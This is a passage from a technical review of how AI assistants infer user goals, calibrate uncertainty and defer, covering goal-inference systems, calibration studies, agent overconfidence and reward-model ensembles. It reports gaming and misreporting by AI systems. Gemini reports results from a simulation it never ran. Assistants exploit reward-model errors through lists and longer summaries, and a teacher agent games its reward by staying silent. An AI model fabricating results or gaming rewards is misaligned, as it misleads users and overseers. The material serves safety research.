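3. The program uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the prior.
4. The program calculates the expected reward of each action, including asking a question, and takes the best.

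An early version of this inference used networks trained for a single task. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, had pairs of people play a flight-booking game, in which one player had preferences over eight features of a flight and described the flight they wanted out of three. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" has picked out a flight, but has also suggested that the airline matters, since they could have called the same flight "the expensive one". Lin and colleagues therefore modelled what people say as an equal mixture of two habits:

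P(*u* | θ) = ½ · P(*u* | the best flight under θ) + ½ · P(*u* | θ).

They fitted networks to the players' 2,568 utterances and applied Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. The inferred preferences picked the right flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the inference used only the choice of flight and 57.8% when it used only the description of preferences. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would have given 60.2%.

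### Cocoa or noodles

A general-purpose language model removes the need to collect data for each task. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, give the example of a user who says "I'd like something sweet" to an assistant that is considering two goals, cocoa and noodles. If π(*u*, *g*) is the probability that the model gives to the utterance *u* when it plays a person with goal *g*, their formula is

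P(*u* | *g*) = π(*u*, *g*) / Σ_ĝ π(*u*, ĝ).

This formula already gives a posterior over the goals, with a uniform prior built in, although the paper presents it as a likelihood. Its values add up to one over the goals, whereas a likelihood adds up to one over everything the person might say. Bayes' rule gives the same values when every goal on the list has the same prior, because the prior then cancels.

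Suppose the model gives the sentence a probability of 2% if the person wants cocoa and 0.1% if they want noodles. The formula then gives cocoa a probability of 2/2.1, or 95%. If it is dinner time and only one user in ten wants cocoa, the correct probability is (0.1 × 2)/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 69%. Suppose also that the right item is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking first reduces the value by 2, so asking is worth 8. Fetching cocoa is worth about 9 at 95% but only 3.8 at 69%, so the assistant fetches cocoa when it should ask.

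A uniform prior over phrases also depends on how the model words its proposals. If the list contains "wants cocoa", "wants hot chocolate", "wants a chocolate drink" and "wants noodles", chocolate drinks get 75% of the probability before the user has said anything. The program needs to merge goals that mean the same thing.

The published pseudocode has a further problem in the second round, because the update receives the list of goals and the transcript but not the previous belief. If the user adds "something warm", which is equally probable under both goals, Bayes' rule would leave cocoa at 95%, but an update that starts again from equal priors returns it to 50%. The model's input includes the earlier sentence, but only as context for scoring the new one, so the program loses the evidence it provided. Multiplying the new likelihoods by the previous belief would fix this.

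To detect when the true goal is missing, Ma and colleagues add an "unspecified goal", for which the model simulates a person without being told what that person wants. If the listed goals are cocoa and noodles and the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the unspecified goal may explain the words better than either, and the program then prompts the model for new goals. This improves on the "none of these" hypothesis that treats every action as equally likely, because it models a person with an unlisted goal as still talking like a person.

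The test of this inference used multiple-choice questions with five answers each, and four paraphrases of every answer served as the 20 possible goals. An 8-billion-parameter model identified a paraphrase of the correct answer 94.4% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so 88.3% of the time. Adding the unspecified goal lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. But the "utterance" was the correct answer in its original wording, so the test mostly measured whether the model could recognize a paraphrase.

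In complete tasks with simulated users, the advantage was less clear. Human raters judged the final shopping baskets and the actions of a simulated household robot. They found no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the whole conversation. Both versions did better than one in which the language model just named the most likely goal.

### GOOD and goals that change

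The same group extended the assistance game itself in *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), since revised as *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Instead of being fixed and coming from a known set, as in the usual game, θ is a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add "no dairy".

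Exact inference in this game is intractable. The group's system, GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue), approximates it, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the result is optimal. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. The current version then ranks the remaining sets with a tournament instead of the 2024 formula. The model compares two sets at a time and judges which is likelier given the conversation. The likelier set gains two win points and the other gains two loss points. In a tie, both gain a win if they seem equally likely, or a loss if they seem equally unlikely. The score of a set is

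wins / (wins + losses),

and the program treats a set as likely if its score is high enough and its estimated variance low enough. Another prompt gives the likely sets to a language model that chooses the next action, and also lists the doubtful ones so that it can ask about them.

These scores can put goals in the right order, but they are not a posterior, so they don't provide the probabilities needed to work out whether a question is worth asking. Suppose set A beats B and C, and B beats C. Their scores are 100%, 50% and 0%, which add up to 150%. The scores would be the same whether the true probabilities were 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% or 40%, 35% and 25%, although an assistant should probably act in the first case and ask in the second. More comparisons can also reduce the variance without the user saying anything new.

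The tournament ranked goals well, but a perfect ranking is of little use if the model fails to propose the right goal. On 30 multiple-choice questions, with paraphrases of the right answer among the options, the tournament always ranked one of those paraphrases first. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal succeeded about 60% of the time. In a harder version, the model had to propose the goals itself, and the right one could be missing. The tournament's success rate fell to 33.3%, compared with 36.7% for a model that answered the question without any list.

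Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on shopping, household and programming tasks. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants without a list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models did most of the scoring, though a small comparison with human raters gave similar rankings. GOOD scored far higher on interpretability, but that result was almost guaranteed because the scoring rules penalized any system that displayed no goals.

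### CLIPS and the use of a planner

People often leave out of an instruction what the listener can work out from the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses a planner to infer what was left out. One of its test worlds is a grid with four gems, some behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. The person wants one of the gems, and might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys.

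CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a plan for both players, follows their own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of its important steps. It starts with every goal equally likely and updates as follows:

1. For each gem, the planner works out how the two players could reach it together.
2. It calculates how probable the person's latest move would be under that plan, assuming that people usually but not always choose good moves.
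3. If the person spoke, the program lists the short commands that could summarize the plan, such as "hand over key 2", and a language model estimates how likely someone is to express each command in the words the person used.
4. The program updates the belief in each goal:

new belief(*g*) ∝ old belief(*g*) × P(move | plan) × Σ_*c* P(words | *c*) · P(*c* | plan).

For each action the assistant could take, the program then averages the remaining cost of reaching each goal, weighted by the goal's probability under this belief. It picks the action with the lowest average.

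By design, the update excludes the assistant's own moves. If it treated them as part of the person's plan, an assistant that had not yet moved might conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem world and 25 in a simulated household, and gave the gem problems to 100 people for comparison.

| | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Correct share of the help chosen, gems |
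|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% | 97% |
| Inference from words only | 55% | 37% | 90% |
| Inference from moves only | 31% | 25% | 43% |
| GPT-4V, prompted directly | 29% | – | 39% |
| People | 67% | – | 83% |

No method could reach 100% in the first two columns, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to identify the goal. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and a good assistant should infer that the person needs three of each. In a gem problem, someone asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two red doors. CLIPS chooses the door that leads to both gems the person might want, which is sensible while the goal is uncertain.

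GPT-4V is now an old model, so its poor result is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with the two partial versions of CLIPS is more informative because it shows that combining words with moves helped a good deal.

CLIPS has two limits. It checks every possible goal, which is feasible for four gems but not for everything a person might request. It also can't ask questions, and because it evaluates actions as if it will know the goal from the next step onwards, asking would seem a waste of time even if it could. So although developers can read a CLIPS assistant's belief, the assistant doesn't calculate the value of waiting for the person, which the off-switch result depends on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over future beliefs as a remedy.

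### Whether the probabilities are fit for use

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin flips to test the probabilities that language models supply. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports that every model assigned heads a higher probability than tails before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which generally kept heads at 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Example flips worked much better. The models then updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, though they gave older flips less weight, and most of the remaining error came from their initial bias towards heads.

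If a sentence about how often a coin lands heads has little effect on a model's output, a sentence about how many users want cocoa may not have much effect either. This is an argument for keeping the prior in the program, where a developer can set it.

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with hypotheses expressed in words. In 20 Questions, models concentrated their probability on a few answers and often suggested ones that earlier replies had ruled out. Their system asks the model for a varied list of candidates, has it check each one against every previous reply, removes failures and duplicates, and gives the rest equal probability.

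It then chooses the question with the largest expected information gain,

H[*p*(*y*)] − E_θ[H[*p*(*y* | θ)]],

where H is entropy and *y* is the reply. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the part that would remain even if the program knew the answer to the game. In an illustration with famous people as the candidates, asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the reply would be just as hard to predict for a known person.

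With GPT-4o and a list of animals, the system won 93% of games, compared with 45% when the model was simply prompted to ask good questions. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the checks on the list, the win rate fell to 25%.

Choudhury and colleagues also found that the order of the calculation matters. A program can draw a hypothesis and ask the model how probable each reply is given that hypothesis, or draw a reply and ask how probable each hypothesis is given that reply. A coherent model would give the same joint probabilities either way. In the animal game, the program won 93% of games with the first method and 70% with the second. They recommend asking the model for probabilities over whichever variable is simpler, which here was the yes-or-no reply.

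However, consistent updating doesn't guarantee good results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly.

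This could happen, for example, when a user repeats a point. Suppose "I'm on a budget" and "nothing too expensive" are each four times as probable if the user wants the cheapest flight. A program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 16, which raises a 50% belief to 94%. If the user was only repeating the point, 80% would be more accurate. A model that habitually discounts repeated points would do better than the program.

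### What reasoning models change

Most of these results come from models that answered without first reasoning at length. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models. They invented worlds of proteins and gave the models the prior, the exact rules linking each protein to experimental results, and some results. The models had to state the probability of each protein.

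Without reasoning, models soon departed from Bayes' rule. In one simple case, Gemma 4 gave the two remaining candidates 64% and 36% instead of the correct 97% and 3%. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures. Across the simple worlds, reasoning models stayed close to the exact answer however many experiments they were given. In 20 Questions, the best reasoning model remained mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten replies.

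In the harder worlds, no formula gives the answer, so a program has to find it by simulation. The next table shows one such case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 27% |

When Gemini had no way to run code, it correctly decided that it needed a simulation, but then reported results from one it had never run. An assistant that did this when inferring a user's goals would hold a baseless belief about them while appearing to have an excellent reason for it.

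Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to work through the same steps itself. The prompt did about as well, so the program around the model may no longer improve newer models' accuracy in this game. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, so that people can inspect it and the beliefs stay consistent between conversations.

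The second reason is strong. When they asked models for the probabilities of future events in separate conversations, the answers often contradicted each other. Gemini put the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election at 50%, and the chance that someone else wins at 55%. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures". For nearly every model and type of question, more than half of the cases contained a contradiction. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

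This matters for the procedure at the start of this section because it scores each goal in a separate prompt. Rescaling makes the beliefs add up to one, but it doesn't correct for the effects of wording. If the model assigns the user's words a probability of 3% under each of two goals, both goals get a belief of 50%. If rephrasing one goal raises that probability to 10%, the belief in that goal rises to 77%, although the user has said nothing more. Developers can test for this by rephrasing every goal and checking whether the belief changes.

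More capable models may need less of this checking. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable pretrained models are more coherent. But an assistant also needs to know what a real person with a given goal would say, and neither the protein tests nor 20 Questions measured this. The protein tests supplied the correct likelihoods, and 20 Questions used the model's own estimates as the standard. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing models are more cooperative and better organized than real users. This is a reason for doubt, because the 2024 version of GOOD gets its likelihoods from that kind of role-play.

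### A readable belief from an opaque source

The main advantage of keeping the belief in a program is that people can read and change it. If an assistant is about to buy butter for someone who avoids dairy, a developer can check whether "no dairy" was missing from the list of goals, had a low probability, or was listed but had no effect on the purchase. The user could add the goal in a sentence. Training a model to update its beliefs internally can improve its recommendations, but it leaves no comparable list to edit.

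The objection is that the goals and scores still come from a network that nobody fully understands. A model could leave out goals that were rare in its training data, or consistently overrate goals that suit its maker, and the program would process these numbers like any others. How serious this is depends on how many of the steps the network controls.

| | 2024 version of GOOD | Current GOOD | CLIPS |
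|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Language model | Language model | Programmer |
| Prior | Equal for all listed goals | None stated | Equal for all goals |
| Evidence for a goal | Language model's probability for the user's words | Language model's comparisons | Planner, with a language model for the wording |
| Choice of action | Language model | Language model | Program that minimizes expected cost |

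In CLIPS, the language model can cause the program to misinterpret a sentence, but it can't add a goal or choose an action, and the person's moves provide evidence that doesn't pass through the language model. However, a programmer has to describe the whole world in advance. GOOD can handle goals that nobody anticipated, but it uses the network for nearly every decision that the theory assigns to explicit calculation.

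A readable belief is also less useful if it doesn't control what the assistant does. GOOD's action model receives the whole conversation as well as the list of goals, so it could infer what the user wants from the conversation and ignore the list. Beliefs inside a network raise the same problem. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* offers a related test, which identifies cases where a model's stated probabilities can't be the ones behind its decisions. Because GOOD's belief is text, a developer can easily test its effect directly by deleting "no dairy" from the list, leaving the conversation unchanged, and seeing what the assistant buys. If it makes the same purchase either way, the list did not determine that choice. Giving the action model only the list would force it to rely on the stated belief, but it would lose any detail that the list leaves out.

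Developers should test the likelihoods, like any other human model, on real people whose goals are known. For some of these people, the test should leave the right goal off the list. The system should then favour the unspecified goal or ask a question, rather than become confident in whichever remaining goal sounds closest.

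## Keeping uncertainty reliable on unfamiliar inputs

An assistant that asks when it is unsure protects its user only if it is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose again that doing what the user wants is worth 10, doing the opposite is worth −10, and asking first reduces the value by 2. Asking is then better whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A network that puts this chance at 3% when it is really 30% will act without asking, because its estimate implies an expected value of 9.4. The true expected value of acting is 4, and asking would have been worth 8.

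A network may be uncertain about what a user wants for two reasons. First, the user's behaviour may be ambiguous, because people who behaved the same way in training wanted different things. Log loss trains a network to report this uncertainty. Second, the input may be unlike anything in training, so that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for this input. Training does not teach the network to report this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, because the loss is never computed on such inputs.

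Good calibration on familiar inputs is no evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. For example, two networks trained on house plans could agree about every house and be right 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence. Any test on houses would give them the same score, but when a user wants a bridge, one might report 50% confidence in its best guess and the other 99%.

### Calibration under shift

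The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on distorted ones, using 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. To measure calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

One of the methods they compared was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on examples held back from training. If one of two answers scores 4 higher than the other, the network's confidence in it is 98%, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 88%. The method worked well on clear or slightly distorted pictures, but its error rose sharply as the distortion grew, because a correction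 that suits clear pictures is too small for blurred ones.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks kept uncertainty estimates most reliable under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But when Ovadia and colleagues showed non-digit images to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced confident answers.

### How the main methods work

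A group of separately trained networks is called an ensemble. Its members start from different random weights, so they may end up with different answers wherever the training data leave the answer open. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is

H[average prediction] − average of H[each member's prediction],

where H is entropy. If two networks both give tea and coffee 50% each, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. The networks agree that the evidence is ambiguous. If one gives tea 99% and the other gives coffee 99%, the average is again 50%, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the difference is 0.92. An assistant should probably ask in both cases, but only in the second does the measure suggest that the input is unfamiliar.

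Two methods need less computation because they get many versions from one network. Dropout switches off random units on each run, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. Variational methods learn a range of plausible values for each weight, then draw from those ranges.

All of these methods detect an unfamiliar input only if the versions disagree about it. Versions trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then the measured uncertainty is close to zero.

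Larger networks may make uncertainty estimates less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained digit classifiers of different widths and found that wider ensemble members disagreed less, although their accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch proposes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so each member resembles a small ensemble. Similarly, ten polls of 10,000 people will differ less than ten polls of 100, but they can all miss the same group of voters.

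In these experiments, disagreement was smaller in absolute terms in the wider networks, but it was still slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. An assistant that asks whenever disagreement passes a fixed threshold would therefore ask less often if its developers enlarged the networks. Kirsch could recover some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into smaller ones.

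Another approach doesn't need disagreement. It measures how far the network's hidden state *h* is from the hidden states that occurred in training, for example by

√(*h*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h*),

where *h* is measured from a reference point and Σ describes how the training states varied. A departure counts for more in a direction in which the training states hardly varied. The weakness is that the distance depends on what the network has learned to represent. The CoinRun agent that could hand control to a mentor apparently didn't represent the coin, so a coin in a strange place would hardly have changed its hidden state.

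### Confidence in language models

Developers can ask a language model how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models and six sets of questions, and registered their analysis in advance. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Averaging hides the fact that the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, they had to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. When the guess had to be within a year, they reported 34% confidence on average, but according to life tables, their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. This matters for deference because an assistant with the same pattern would ask unnecessary questions about easy requests and skip necessary ones about hard requests. Reasoning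 models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for chat models.

How often a model repeats an answer also indicates its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, this confidence was well calibrated for models that had only learned to predict text, as long as they answered directly. After training on human preferences or rewards, it was often too high.

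The reason is that the log loss used to train models to predict text favours probabilities that match the evidence, while a reward for right answers does not. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evidence gives the first a 60% chance of being right, and the model earns one point for a right answer. Giving the first answer 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, and giving it every time earns 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards giving the likelier answer every time, however weak the evidence.

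In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after training on preferences. Step-by-step reasoning could also break calibration. According to the theory, this is because a model can't predict its own answer before it has done the reasoning. The theory covers only data like the training data, so even a well-calibrated text predictor may be badly calibrated on unfamiliar requests.

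Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model became more accurate at mathematics during such training, but its overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give both "I don't know" and wrong answers a score of zero, which makes guessing the better strategy.

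Developers can train models to state more accurate confidence, but the improvement only partly transfers to unfamiliar problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such method cut calibration error from 34 to 14 points on problems like those in training, and from 47 to 25 on other kinds. On those other kinds, however, the probability that the model gave a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one (AUROC) fell from 0.66 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Combining the method with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence gave better results than that reinforcement learning alone.

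Comparing several answers from the same model is of limited help in detecting errors. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than two thirds of one class of errors persisted across ten fresh samples from the same model. Among answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends comparing different models instead, and finds that this catches some confident errors. But different models learn from much of the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 91%. *Correlated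 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so comparing models could become less useful as they improve.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent that works for an hour has many chances to stop and ask, if it can tell that things are going wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in three leading models of late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, first while the agent was working and then by reviewing the finished code.

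| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates in the middle columns fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction only lowered every estimate by a similar amount. For the other two models, estimates fell more on bad code than on good code, though the sample was too small to be sure.

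Inflated estimates can lead agents to accept risky work they should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. The models' decisions roughly maximized expected utility given their own estimates, but the decisions were poor because the estimates were too high. The models therefore roughly met the last listed requirement for the off-switch result, choosing the best action under one's belief, and still took on work they should have declined.

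Confidence scores can also be unreliable until a task is finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models answer hard questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The final score separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no measure they tried averaged more than 0.60 halfway through. They attribute this to agents changing direction, which happened at least once in 87% of runs on one benchmark, so early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. They recommend using the final score to decide whether to start again. This suits web searches, but it comes too late if an assistant has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the user's files.

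Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent in a simulated household to report its chance of success at each step. The reward for a report *c* was 1 − (*c* − Y)², where Y is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30%, and 0.43 by reporting 90%. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

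The trained agent's confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less reliable at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. The number of steps so far and the length of the output can account for some of this apparent skill. In experiments with recorded runs, a formula that used only those two quantities predicted success at least as well as the agent's confidence in two of three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the agent's confidence still had some predictive power.

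All four studies measure confidence in completing a stated task, and that task may not be what the user wants. A coding agent can be rightly confident that its code will pass the tests and still have misunderstood the request. To train agents to defer to users, developers would need to separately measure confidence about what the user wants.

### Uncertainty about the reward

When a learned model supplies the reward, training itself produces unfamiliar inputs. As the assistant learns to produce whatever scores highly, its outputs drift away from the examples the reward model learned from. If the reward model overrates an answer, the assistant learns to give that answer more often.

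Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this by training five reward models from different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true score. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table applies these rules to invented scores for two answers, where one of the five models greatly overrates answer B.

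| Rule | Answer A (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Answer B (1, 1, 1, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −2.5 |

Ranking answers by their mean score puts the overrated answer first, which the two cautious rules avoid. In the experiments, the cautious rules eliminated the problem when the system simply picked the best of many sampled answers. With reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and adding a small penalty for deviating from the original model eliminated it. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the assistant noticeably worse.

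Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules approximate one formula,

−β · log E[exp(−*r*/β)],

where *r* is the uncertain reward. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the lowest score, and the variance rule keeps only the first two terms of an expansion. With β = 1, the formula gives answer B a score of 1.2. The corresponding variance rule gives −2.5, which is below the score of every member, so it can be far more cautious than the disagreement justifies.

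But if all five models give answer B a 9, all of these rules choose it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this happens in practice. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by further training each of five pretrained models five separate times. On familiar data, the models in each set were almost equally accurate. When two models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

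On a summarization task, answers chosen by an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining runs beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Using an ensemble did not stop the assistant from exploiting errors. In the human preference data for one task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the assistant was trained for quality. All the ensemble's members overrated these features, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training moves the assistant's outputs far from that boundary,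 where all the members extrapolate in the same way. They expect dropout to have the same weakness, and recommend methods that account for distance from the data.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) follows that advice by penalizing outputs whose hidden states are far from those of the examples used in earlier training. Other work weights rewards by their estimated reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports less exploitation on three sets of preference data, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds. These methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since weighting by estimated reliability still gives full weight to a reward model that is confidently wrong about an answer.

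These methods lower the reward of a disputed answer, which teaches the assistant to avoid that answer but not to defer to the user. In an assistance game, disagreement about what an answer is worth to the user would be a reason to ask them.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

The penalty for straying from the original model is a safety measure. That model learned to imitate people, so an assistant that stays close to it should avoid doing things that people never do. Cohen, Bengio, Russell et al. (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail in new situations, even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian.

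The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent and the imitator. If the imitator assigns a course of action probability *p*, an agent that always takes it receives a penalty of −log *p*. For a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is about 6.9 nats.

1. The imitator considers every program that might have produced the human behaviour so far, and gives shorter programs a higher prior.
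2. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this program is only slightly longer.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. If the second is 12 bits longer, it keeps a weight of at least 1/4,096 relative to the first.
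4. When the event happens, the agent can adopt the second program's behaviour at a cost of about 8.3 nats. It pays this roughly once, because the imitator then expects the behaviour to continue.

Twelve bits is only an illustration, but the bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how much data the imitator had. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. An imitator that is properly unsure in a new situation spreads its probability widely, so the agent incurs little penalty for taking any action the imitator can't rule out.

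Researchers tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a budget of 20 nats for divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It used most of this budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. A language model that compared the transcripts chose the original model's teacher 89% of the time. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget.

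The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and the experiment didn't confirm every step. In particular, staying silent was a simple behavior, but its simplicity didn't come from earning the most reward. The result is a reason to be wary of a popular safeguard, but it is weaker evidence about how often that safeguard fails.

Their proposed remedy is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which can ask for help. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking. Suppose one model gives archiving a file 70% and deleting it 30%, while another gives archiving 90%, waiting 10% and deleting 0%. The imitator then archives with 70% probability, asks with 30%, and never deletes or waits. If the true model of the person is in the set,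 an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person, and it can't delete a file that the person would never delete.

The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models show how an ensemble can fail to cover them.

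### A deferral test

Developers can't check an assistant's uncertainty on every unfamiliar input, but they can estimate how well it carries over to new ones:

1. Before training, set aside whole kinds of goals, such as all bridges and gardens in a house-building game. Randomly chosen users won't do, because they resemble the users in training.
2. After training, give the assistant decisions for which the right choice is known. Record what it would do and how confident it is.
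3. Sort the decisions by confidence. Suppose that the assistant defers on the least confident 10%, then 20%, and so on, and plot the error rate among the decisions it still makes alone.
4. Repeat this for inputs that the assistant's own training rewards it for reaching. Developers can produce them by training the assistant for longer, or by having it pick the highest-scoring of many candidate actions, and then judging the results against the known goal instead of the learned reward.
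5. Choose a confidence threshold on familiar inputs, as developers would before release, and apply it unchanged to the others.

The figures in this table are invented. They assume 1,000 decisions of each kind.

| Inputs | Errors with no deferral | Errors left after deferring 20% | Errors left after deferring 50% | Share deferred at the fixed threshold | Errors left at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
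| Familiar goals | 10% | 2.5% | 1% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Kinds of goals left out of training | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 28% |
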